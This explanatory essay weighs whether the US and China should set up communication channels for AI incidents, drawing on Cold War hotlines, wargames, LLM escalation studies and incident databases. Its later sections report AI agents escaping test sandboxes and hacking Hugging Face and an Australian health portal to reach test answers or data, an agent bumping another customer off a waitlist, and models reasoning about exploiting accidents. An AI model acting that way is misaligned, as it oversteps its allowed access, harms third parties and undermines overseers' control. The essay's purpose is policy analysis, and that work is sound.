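# Should governments build crisis communication channels for AI incidents before a crisis comes?

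## What is an AI incident channel, and what is the argument for building one now?

A crisis communication channel is an arrangement governments make in advance so they can reach each other quickly in an emergency. The best-known example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war and showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. During the crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegraph runner, and the ambassador could only hope that the runner was not delayed on the way.

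An AI incident channel would serve the same purpose for emergencies in which an AI system goes wrong or falls into the wrong hands. Its advocates mostly have in mind the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI and many reasons to distrust each other. The advocates worry that one government will mistake the other's accident for an attack.

### Incidents, and the ones that could start a conflict

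An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Definitions differ on whether threatened harm counts. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that did or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. The broader definition suits a channel between governments better, because a warning is most useful while there is still time to act on it.

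People who want a channel also set a high threshold for how serious the harm must be. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They exclude slow-moving problems, such as a model whose performance degrades over time.

A destabilizing incident is an AI incident that raises the chance of conflict between states, usually because one of them may take it for a hostile act. Most AI incidents do not affect foreign relations. If hospital software misreads scans, patients suffer, but other states have no cause for alarm. Suppose instead that an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and carries on by itself. Chinese officers tracking it on radar cannot tell that it has malfunctioned. Even if it damages nothing, it may be more dangerous than the hospital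 software, because the officers may think it is hostile and respond.

### Hotlines, notification mechanisms and standing dialogues

A hotline is a direct link between leaders or military commands, by text, telephone or video. The 1963 link is the standard example. The United States and China already have two publicly known hotlines: a line between their capitals dating from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link (DTL) between their defence ministries, agreed in 2008. A hotline only gives a leader a way to get through; someone still has to decide that an event deserves a call, and someone at the other end has to pick up.

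A notification mechanism is a procedure, agreed in advance, for telling another government about a defined kind of event, with named contacts and a set format. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union committed to using their existing hotline to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents, and to giving warning of planned missile launches. The agreement added a shared understanding of which events called for a message.

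Notification between governments is easy to confuse with incident reporting, in which a company tells its own government that something has gone wrong. In NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority. Elmgren and Koh chose the word "notification" for their proposal because "reporting" suggests regulation, and they want the channel to be voluntary.

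In a standing dialogue, the same officials meet regularly to work out definitions and procedures and review past incidents. The US and Chinese militaries have had one since 1998 under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which deals with safety at sea and in the air. At a three-day meeting in Shanghai in November 2026, officers reviewed how the two sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that year, discussed safety measures and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The meetings stopped in August 2022 and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*, and have taken place twice a year since. Meetings on that timetable can mean that the people involved in a crisis have already met and use words in the same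 sense, though they cannot stop a crisis that is already under way.

Governments can combine all of these, as the newer proposals do. Journalists tend to call any of them a "hotline", which causes some confusion because a good objection to a hotline, such as that nobody will answer it, may not apply to a meeting held every six months.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea grew out of Cold War arms control. Before anyone proposed a hotline for AI, the National Security Commission on AI, a US advisory body, suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. The suggestion was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made to keep their navies from colliding. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has also cited the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US-China rivalry.

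Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, called for a hotline about three weeks after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first talks on AI risk. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) argued that efforts to prevent accidents will sometimes fail, so governments also need a way to contain the ones that happen. The hotline could be a new line or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing ones. Ruhl wanted to pair it with an AI version of the 1971 agreement, under which each side might also give notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled weapons. Both are confidence-building measures, which are limited steps, such as advance notice of a missile test, that reduce the fear of surprise attack. They appealed to Ruhl partly because the two governments could take them without first settling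 their dispute over advanced chips.

A second example differs from Ruhl's drone in the South China Sea because the two rivals face a common threat. In it, China learns that an AI system built by a leading laboratory in a third country has begun to amass resources on the world's stock markets and to probe the systems that run critical infrastructure. China calls Washington, and the two have perhaps minutes to act together. Governments would still have a reason to build a channel for cases like this even if they never mistook accidents for attacks.

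The proposal took its present form in 2026 at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would open a dialogue on AI. Elmgren and Koh then published a preview of their research, recommending a light, voluntary notification mechanism run by civilian agencies. By September, Koh, Godek and Elmgren had expanded the proposal to a standing dialogue modelled on the MMCA, with notification as one of its four functions. Their paper, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argues that the time to develop channels is now, "before they are needed in a crisis", because the risk of destabilizing incidents is growing.

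### The argument in five premises

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is this:

1. Destabilizing AI incidents are becoming more likely.
2. When one happens, a rival government may misread it as a deliberate act.
3. A message from the other government can correct the misreading.
4. A channel prepared in advance carries that message better than one improvised during the crisis.
5. The channel costs little beside the harm it could avoid.

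Therefore governments should build the channel now.

People in both China and the United States accept the point about misreading. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that powers which already distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a similar purpose for the official AI dialogue in November 2026, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". For the fourth premise, Elmgren and Koh note that the existing lines have no AI specialists on them and that the two governments share no definitions or procedures for this kind of event. For the fifth, they rank a voluntary channel among the cheapest tools either government has. The third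 premise is the least defended. Most advocates assume that an explanation, once delivered, will do some good, although a government that had launched a real attack would have every reason to send the same explanation.

The premises do not all carry the same weight, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *r* be the number of destabilizing incidents a year, *m* the chance that a rival misreads one badly enough to escalate, and *c* the chance that a message, if it arrives in time, corrects the mistake. Let *a* be the amount by which a prepared channel raises the chance that the message does arrive in time, compared with whatever officials would manage without one. If *H* is the harm that the escalation would do, the channel is worth having when

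*r* × *m* × *c* × *a* × *H* > *K*

where *K* is the yearly cost of the channel, including any harm it does itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a destabilizing incident happens once every twenty years, the chance of a dangerous misreading is 10%, and a message has a 25% chance of correcting it. If a prepared channel raises the chance of the message arriving in time by 20 percentage points, it has a 1 in 4,000 chance of preventing a crisis each year. For a crisis that would do $100 billion of damage, the channel is worth $25 million a year. If the rival never believes what it hears, *c* is zero and the channel is worth nothing for this purpose, however many incidents there are. The same is true if no rival would misread an incident, or if an improvised call would be just as likely to arrive in time.

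So the conclusion needs the last four premises. It doesn't need the first, that incidents are becoming more frequent, because the formula uses the level of *r* and not its growth. A risk that has tripled from almost nothing may still be too small to justify a channel. If the risk has been steady for years at a high enough level, governments should have built the channel long ago. Because a channel takes time to set up and should then last for years, the level that matters is the level while the channel is in use, and the trend helps somewhat in predicting that. But doubting that incidents are becoming more frequent is not by itself a reason against building the channel.

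The formula treats *c* and *a* as separate, but regular meetings might improve both, because officials who have dealt with each other for years may believe a message more readily and send one more quickly. It also leaves out Ruhl's second scenario, in which the two governments work together against a common threat. The more likely such cases are, the more the formula understates a channel's value.

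### What is now in dispute

The United States and China have already accepted the proposal in outline. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. In the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's new name for AI, super intelligence, while the Chinese government kept "AI". Neither government said much about how the channel would work. The practical question is therefore how much to invest in the channel, and how soon.

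Four positions on that question recur:

- Build now: Ruhl and the IAPS researchers want working procedures in place before the first serious test, and so do Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, who call for a habit of talking.
- Talk regularly, but expect little of a crisis line: Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, a former US diplomat's advice to the two governments, recommends steady exchanges about incidents and risks and warns that a hotline could go unused, as the DTL did in 2023.
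- Fix domestic capacity first: Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* comes closest to this view, on the ground that cooperation needs capable institutions at both ends and that neither country has put one clearly in charge of evaluating advanced AI.
- Seek limits on AI instead: US Representative Yassamin Ansari, whom VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes, wants Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

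These are less opposed than they appear. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and want governments to improve it, but they would start on the channel meanwhile because it will also take time to build. A pause, if anyone could secure one, would reduce the number of incidents, but those that still occurred would need explaining. Some of the firmest opponents of limits also favour a channel. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* backs crisis management channels because they would not constrain American AI development, and warns against letting the talks move towards anything enforceable.

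People disagree more sharply about what diplomacy with China can achieve. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of such talks, and six people involved in AI safety work or unofficial dialogues, to rate twelve possible topics for an official AI dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. The sample is small and drawn largely from one diplomat's contacts, but it suggests that people who have held official talks with China expect less from them.

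## How could an AI incident start a crisis between great powers?

An AI incident can start a crisis between great powers only if one government notices it, blames a rival for it, believes the rival acted deliberately and decides it must respond immediately. The rival would then have to retaliate with something more severe. Strategists call this step-by-step increase in severity "escalation", and it can stop at any point.

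People who want a channel have several different incidents in mind, and a message would serve a different purpose in each. Published figures are hard to find, apart from the few minutes that Ruhl allows for a runaway system, so the times in the table are rough judgements based on how fast such events unfold.

| Incident | What the other government sees | What it may wrongly infer | Time to decide | Fact that would correct the error |
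|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous drone, vessel or weapon malfunctions near a rival's forces | An armed machine closing in or opening fire | Someone ordered an attack | Seconds or minutes for the crew on the spot; hours or days for leaders | Nobody gave the order, and the operator has lost control or switched the machine off |
| An AI agent breaks into foreign systems without its maker's intent | An intrusion from a company or data centre in the rival country | State spying, or preparation for sabotage | Usually days; perhaps hours if it reaches power or military networks | The agent's logs and the task its maker gave it |
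| A third party stages an attack with a stolen or open model | An attack that uses the rival's technology, perhaps with planted clues | The rival's government did it or let it happen | Hours to weeks | Who controlled the accounts and servers, and how they got the model |
| An AI decision aid gives commanders a false warning or bad advice | Forces going on alert for no visible reason | The alert is cover for a first strike | Minutes after a missile warning; days after a bad intelligence assessment | The alert answers a false alarm, and no attack is under way on either side |
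| A system escapes its developer's control and spreads across borders | Unexplained intrusions or trades in several countries at once | A hostile state is directing them | Minutes to days | Where the system came from, and that its developer cannot stop it |

### How each route works

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame in which an AI weapon malfunctions. Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The American crews are overworked, and their commander asks to switch on a new defence system in which AI picks the targets and, if allowed, fires by itself. The president agrees. After three days and hundreds of close encounters, a destroyer using the system opens fire on the boats and causes heavy casualties. People in China treat the fishermen killed on the boats as heroes and call for the United States to be punished.

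A message between capitals could not have stopped the first shots, but it could affect what Chinese leaders did next. Washington could truthfully say that nobody had ordered the shooting, which might persuade Beijing that no wider attack was coming. That would do less to calm the anger, because the president had chosen to let a machine decide. Ruhl's stray drone is much easier to explain because it hits nothing.

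The 214 security experts who played this game, in 48 teams, all took the American side, so the results don't show how Chinese officials would read the shooting. The teams' advice on using the system did not vary detectably with its stated accuracy (70–85% in some games, 95–99% in others) or with how well the crew had trained on it, but their advice after the misfire depended on whether China seemed to want a fight or to keep things as they were. If Chinese officials think similarly, their view of American aims before the accident may matter more than a technical account of what went wrong.

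An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, could cause trouble between governments without using a weapon. CISS, the Tsinghua centre, cites a report that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies are based in the United States, so no rival government had reason to take offence. If the agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, the defenders would have attempted attribution, which means working out who caused an event and whether it was deliberate. They might well have traced the agent correctly to an American company, but then wrongly blamed the American government.

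Governments spy on each other all the time and seldom treat it as an act of war, so they would usually have days to investigate an intrusion by an AI agent. The exception is an agent that reaches the controls of a power grid or a military command network, where spying looks much like preparing an attack and the defenders may not want to wait to find out which it is.

An attack staged by a third party is harder to attribute. Anyone can download an open model, so investigators who find a Chinese one behind an attack on an American bank learn almost nothing about who ran it. If the model was stolen, there are slightly fewer suspects. The attacker may also plant evidence to make the two governments blame each other. The accused government at first knows no more than the victim, so it can deny involvement at once but has to investigate before it can add anything useful.

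With decision aids, the faulty AI belongs to the government that makes the mistake. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, an article by Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two examples: a model that wrongly assesses an adversary's intentions, and a tool that recommends a threat with unwarranted confidence. Suppose a Chinese system falsely reports that American bombers are preparing to strike, and China puts its missile forces on alert. The Americans see the alert, find no reason for it, and may suspect that China is about to attack.

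The Americans could correct the original error, but they don't know that anyone has made it. A notification mechanism would therefore not help at first, because the Americans see no incident to report. A line on which the Chinese could ask a question would help, provided their officers were willing to doubt their own system long enough to use it.

### Suspected attackers and shared victims

In some of these incidents one government suspects the other of an attack, while in others both are victims or bystanders. A message between the governments is useful in either case, though for different reasons.

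A government suspected of an attack needs to convince its rival that it didn't intend one, but the rival can't observe its intentions. A real attacker would also deny intending an attack, so the denial helps only to the extent that the rival has reason to believe it. The rival can check some details immediately. If the US Navy says that a drone will turn south in ten minutes and then run out of fuel, Chinese radar operators can watch whether it does.

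Governments harmed by the same runaway AI system need to tell each other what it looks like on a network, which servers it is using, and what has stopped it elsewhere. The receiving government can test most of this on its own machines, so it needs much less trust in the sender. The main benefit is that the receiver can act sooner. But a useful warning may reveal how the sender found out about the threat, or which of the sender's own systems have failed.

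The same technical event can fall on either side of this line. In Ruhl's scenario, the runaway system comes from a third country. If it came from a laboratory in California instead and was draining accounts in Shanghai, China would be the victim and would naturally suspect the United States. That version seems more likely than Ruhl's, since American and Chinese companies build the most advanced systems. An attack by a third party may begin with one government accusing the other and end with both looking for the same criminals, provided that neither retaliates before the investigators finish.

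Unofficial talks have had some success with shared threats. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, report that they travelled to China two weeks before the May summit to discuss loss of control over AI, and found a basis for structured dialogue. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits a long-running dialogue between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, with progress that includes a Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors. Neither side has to accuse the other when discussing these threats. But the argument that a channel could prevent war rests mostly on incidents where one side suspects the other, such as a stray drone. Governments could quite easily agree on a channel that covers runaway systems and criminals but leaves out those incidents.

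### What simulated crises have found

Researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, act in simulated crises. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored every action for escalation, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one.

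All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated significantly by the end. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear attack, and the two other models with safety training chose one in roughly 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without that training did so in about 7% of its actions.

In these results, games that opened with a cyberattack did not produce consistently higher scores than games that opened in peace. The average was higher for two of the safety-trained models and lower for the other two. Scores drifted upwards whether or not the game opened with an attack. These results were a reasonable warning about letting the models of 2023 run foreign policy, but they are weak evidence that an incident sets off escalation.

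The behaviour was also fairly easy to change. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the peaceful scenario with one small model. Telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. Results from one small model are weak evidence for that, and scores still rose over the 14 days under every setting, but the study does show that a few dozen words of instructions can greatly reduce escalation.

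*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is more relevant to accidents. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Whenever a model chose an action at or above the level of nuclear signalling, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident, though it could say so in its next public statement.

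Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and twice an accident turned a lesser nuclear choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Payne quotes reasoning from several models about how to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2's reasoning described an accident as opening a "madman" window, in which its rival might think it capable of anything. Payne doesn't report how often explanations succeeded, so the games don't settle whether an honest one would have worked. They do illustrate why a rival might doubt it, because a leader who has frightened an opponent by accident may prefer to leave the opponent frightened.

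At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. The rules partly explain this, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the two effects are hard to separate. Still, the pattern fits the worry that incidents which leave minutes to decide are more dangerous than those which leave days.

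In both Rivera's and Payne's games the models acted as leaders, which no government proposes. The more realistic danger is that officials ask a model for advice, and two studies by a team from CSIS and the company Scale AI test this more directly. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 66,473 questions, drawn from 400 scenarios, to seven models. The advice differed a good deal between models, and the models often recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

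*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nuclear crises and related decisions, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them 8–22% of the time, depending on the model. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

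These numbers are milder than those in the CSIS article, which Jensen and Atalan wrote before the May summit. They reported there that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, recommended nuclear use more than 10% of the time in a follow-up study of seven models. The benchmark paper, which appears to be the finished version of that study, does not support that figure or a contrast between Chinese and American models. The two models that chose nuclear options most often were Chinese, but so was ERNIE, which chose them least often.

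The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same history of a worsening crisis and asked each to make one decision as a country's strategic adviser. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The advice studies are evidence that a decision aid can give forceful and inconsistent advice, but not that a commander would follow it, so they support only part of one route to a crisis. The questions were multiple choice, no human received the answers, and neither CSIS study compared the models with human experts. A military would also add its own instructions and documents to the system, which could make the advice better or worse. Of these experiments, only the wargame with the misfiring destroyer put a human team in a crisis that an AI failure had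 caused.

### Reasons to doubt that an incident would go that far

No publicly known AI incident has set off an armed crisis between great powers. Officials have also shown restraint in other kinds of frightening events. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days, and the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. Rivera and colleagues note that people in comparable wargames and in real situations tend to be more cautious than the language models they tested.

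This is a good reason to think that most AI incidents would end in a protest, but it is less reassuring about the rare bad case. Payne points out that the record covers only about 80 years and that everyone who studies it lives in a world where each crisis happened to end without nuclear war. The people in the misfire wargame were not especially restrained either. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that previously cautious teams had a 65% chance of responding aggressively after the shooting. However, they count deterrence and intelligence-gathering as aggressive, so the figure overstates how warlike the teams were.

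Restraint in 1983 and 2001 also depended on people having a chance to exercise it. Petrov had a reason to distrust the machine, and an AI system that combined many sources into one high-confidence assessment might not have shown him such an obvious flaw. In 2001 the leaders had 11 days, but if a malfunctioning drone met an automated defence system that fired back, both sides could suffer casualties before any officer made a decision.

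Leaders would probably still have hours to respond after that, and their response would depend on what else was happening. In a quiet month, Chinese officers who saw a stray American drone would most likely follow it and complain. During a blockade of Taiwan, they would already be expecting an attack and would have much less reason to wait for an explanation.

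## Are such incidents becoming more likely?

Serious AI incidents are becoming more frequent, at least the kind in which AI agents break into computer systems. It is harder to tell whether a crisis between great powers is becoming more likely as a result, because very few incidents could turn into one. The number of crises to expect in a year is the product of three numbers:

- frequency, the number of serious AI incidents in a year
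- misreading, the share of those incidents that a rival government takes for a hostile act
- escalation, the share of those misreadings that lead to an armed confrontation

The product is roughly *r* × *m* in the earlier formula. Separating the steps makes it harder to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. Suppose, with invented figures again, that 20 serious incidents happen each year, a rival misreads one in 50, and one misreading in 20 escalates. That would produce one crisis every 50 years on average. If the number of incidents doubled, there would be one every 25 years. If governments also grew used to stray AI agents and misread only one incident in 100, the average would return to one every 50 years.

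Only the frequency of incidents has much data behind it. The evidence on misreading consists of a few recent cases, and the evidence on escalation comes mostly from confrontations that did not involve AI.

### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that editors compile mainly from news reports. It has 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists another 148 that the editors added between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618.

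The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to scan the news and label events, so its numbers are much larger. The monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), and the OECD total was almost 18,000 by the end of September.

These totals are poor evidence about conflict between states, because most of the entries have nothing to do with it. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, sorted 346 of the database's cases from 2025. They found 179 that involved deepfakes and 132 that involved fraud, with 107 involving both, so about 59% of the cases involved at least one of the two.

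Each entry also counts once, however serious it is. In incident 1477, a scammer used an AI-generated picture of a lost puppy to ask a Florida couple for vet's fees. Incident 1492 is an American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part.

The editors' interests also affect the numbers. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through older local news, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

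The OECD's software includes an even broader range of events. Of the 17 newest entries in mid-September 2026, eight were hazards, events that had not yet harmed anyone. Most of those were speeches and warnings, and two covered the same appeal by AI company heads for slower development. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) therefore describes which themes are gaining or losing a share of media coverage, a measure that reflects journalists' attention as well as harm.

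The OECD also points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is little help in judging the risk of a crisis, though it would reassure someone deciding whether to use an AI product. News about harmless chatbots can lower the share even if the number of dangerous incidents stays the same.

The databases also miss some of the events that would matter most. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies avoid documenting harms because the records could help people sue them. Armed forces have even stronger reasons for secrecy. In June 2025, an unmanned US Navy vessel reportedly received a command by mistake and capsized a support boat. This is one of the few database entries that resemble the accidents advocates of a crisis channel worry about, and the editors added it about a year after the event.

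A newer and more relevant count comes from the Loss of Control Observatory, which collects posts on X in which users describe AI systems that disobeyed or deceived them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helps fund it. Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports that the observatory found more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 over the year. Most did no serious harm. In one, an Australian gym member's agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get its user a morning slot. The Hugging Face break-in also happened in July and may have encouraged more people to post.

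### Break-ins that nobody ordered

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents did so.

The main victim was Hugging Face, where the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models. It shut the agents out after two days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but still didn't know whose agents they were.

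OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that they were its own. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally, but sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say the team did so only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI knew about it.

No government is publicly known to have treated the break-in as a hostile act by the United States. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, described the break-in as a test by OpenAI. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that state-led social media accounts in China promoted the story that OpenAI had lost control of its model, while a science ministry newspaper covered the incident in neutral, technical language.

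China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, later wrote about a related case in which OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' website and posted more than 10,000 messages to each other. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that the ministry used the case to call for stronger safeguards. An intelligence agency looking for a pretext could have used the same case to say something much worse.

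But Hugging Face misread the event at first. Its disclosure described an attacker "bound by no usage policy" and considered whether someone had tricked a commercial model into helping or was using an open one. It didn't mention the possibility that a company's test had gone wrong. A government ministry with the same logs could easily have made the same mistake, and OpenAI didn't explain what had happened until ten days after the break-in began.

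Other companies then searched their own records. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that, during tests, Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, and a Meta model broke into one company. OpenAI's two confirmed cases bring the total to nine. At least four happened before the Hugging Face break-in, so the burst of announcements after July makes the problem look more sudden than it was.

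Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins, or about one in every 47,000 runs. Even at that rate, break-ins can still happen regularly if companies run millions of agents. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but most of them probably gave the agent less opportunity to break in than a hacking test does.

### The Australian portal

In OpenAI's other confirmed case, an agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal in June 2026. The portal belonged to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. The Tribune's *In world’s 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records.

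OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that staff first noticed the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard four days later.

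Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive and warned of legal consequences. His government set up a taskforce but didn't accuse Washington of an attack. Australia is a close American ally, so this was a very favourable case. The Australians also seem to have learned of the break-in from the email that explained it, so they never had to interpret an unexplained intrusion, which is the situation a crisis channel would exist for.

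Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, found that AI agents had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June. When Transluce told the Canadian government in late September, the lab still couldn't say with confidence that the agents came from OpenAI.

### A campaign that somebody did order

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI, to do most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-in attempts succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September and alerted the affected organisations and the authorities during its investigation, well before the public announcement.

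If Anthropic's attribution is right, anyone who took this campaign for a hostile act by a state was correct, and a crisis channel would have had no misunderstanding to correct. The campaign led to no publicly known military response. It is evidence that states now use AI agents for spying. This could make the accidental break-ins more dangerous, because an investigator who finds an AI agent inside a ministry's network now has a precedent for suspecting a foreign intelligence service.

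### Capability and exposure

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. According to AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a fictional company. It succeeded in three of its ten attempts.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI acknowledges that its ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. A bank with a competent security team would be harder to break into.

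Models are also quickly getting better at cyberattacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the Hugging Face break-in, attack real software and hardware. The newer model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top difficulty category. Irregular also ran the tests during which Google's and Meta's models escaped.

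AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or almost sixfold growth each year. Newer models have since exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

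Criminals and smaller states get similar abilities some months later through open models. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent jumps in ability as quickly.

More capable AI systems do not necessarily cause more incidents. *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns against using advanced capability as a proxy for risk, because many recorded harms come from narrow, specialised systems. Developers may also get better at restraining agents. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to persist with destructive actions, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over unauthorised behaviour.

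Even an accidental break-in, though, requires a model that can get through a company's defences, and many more models now can.

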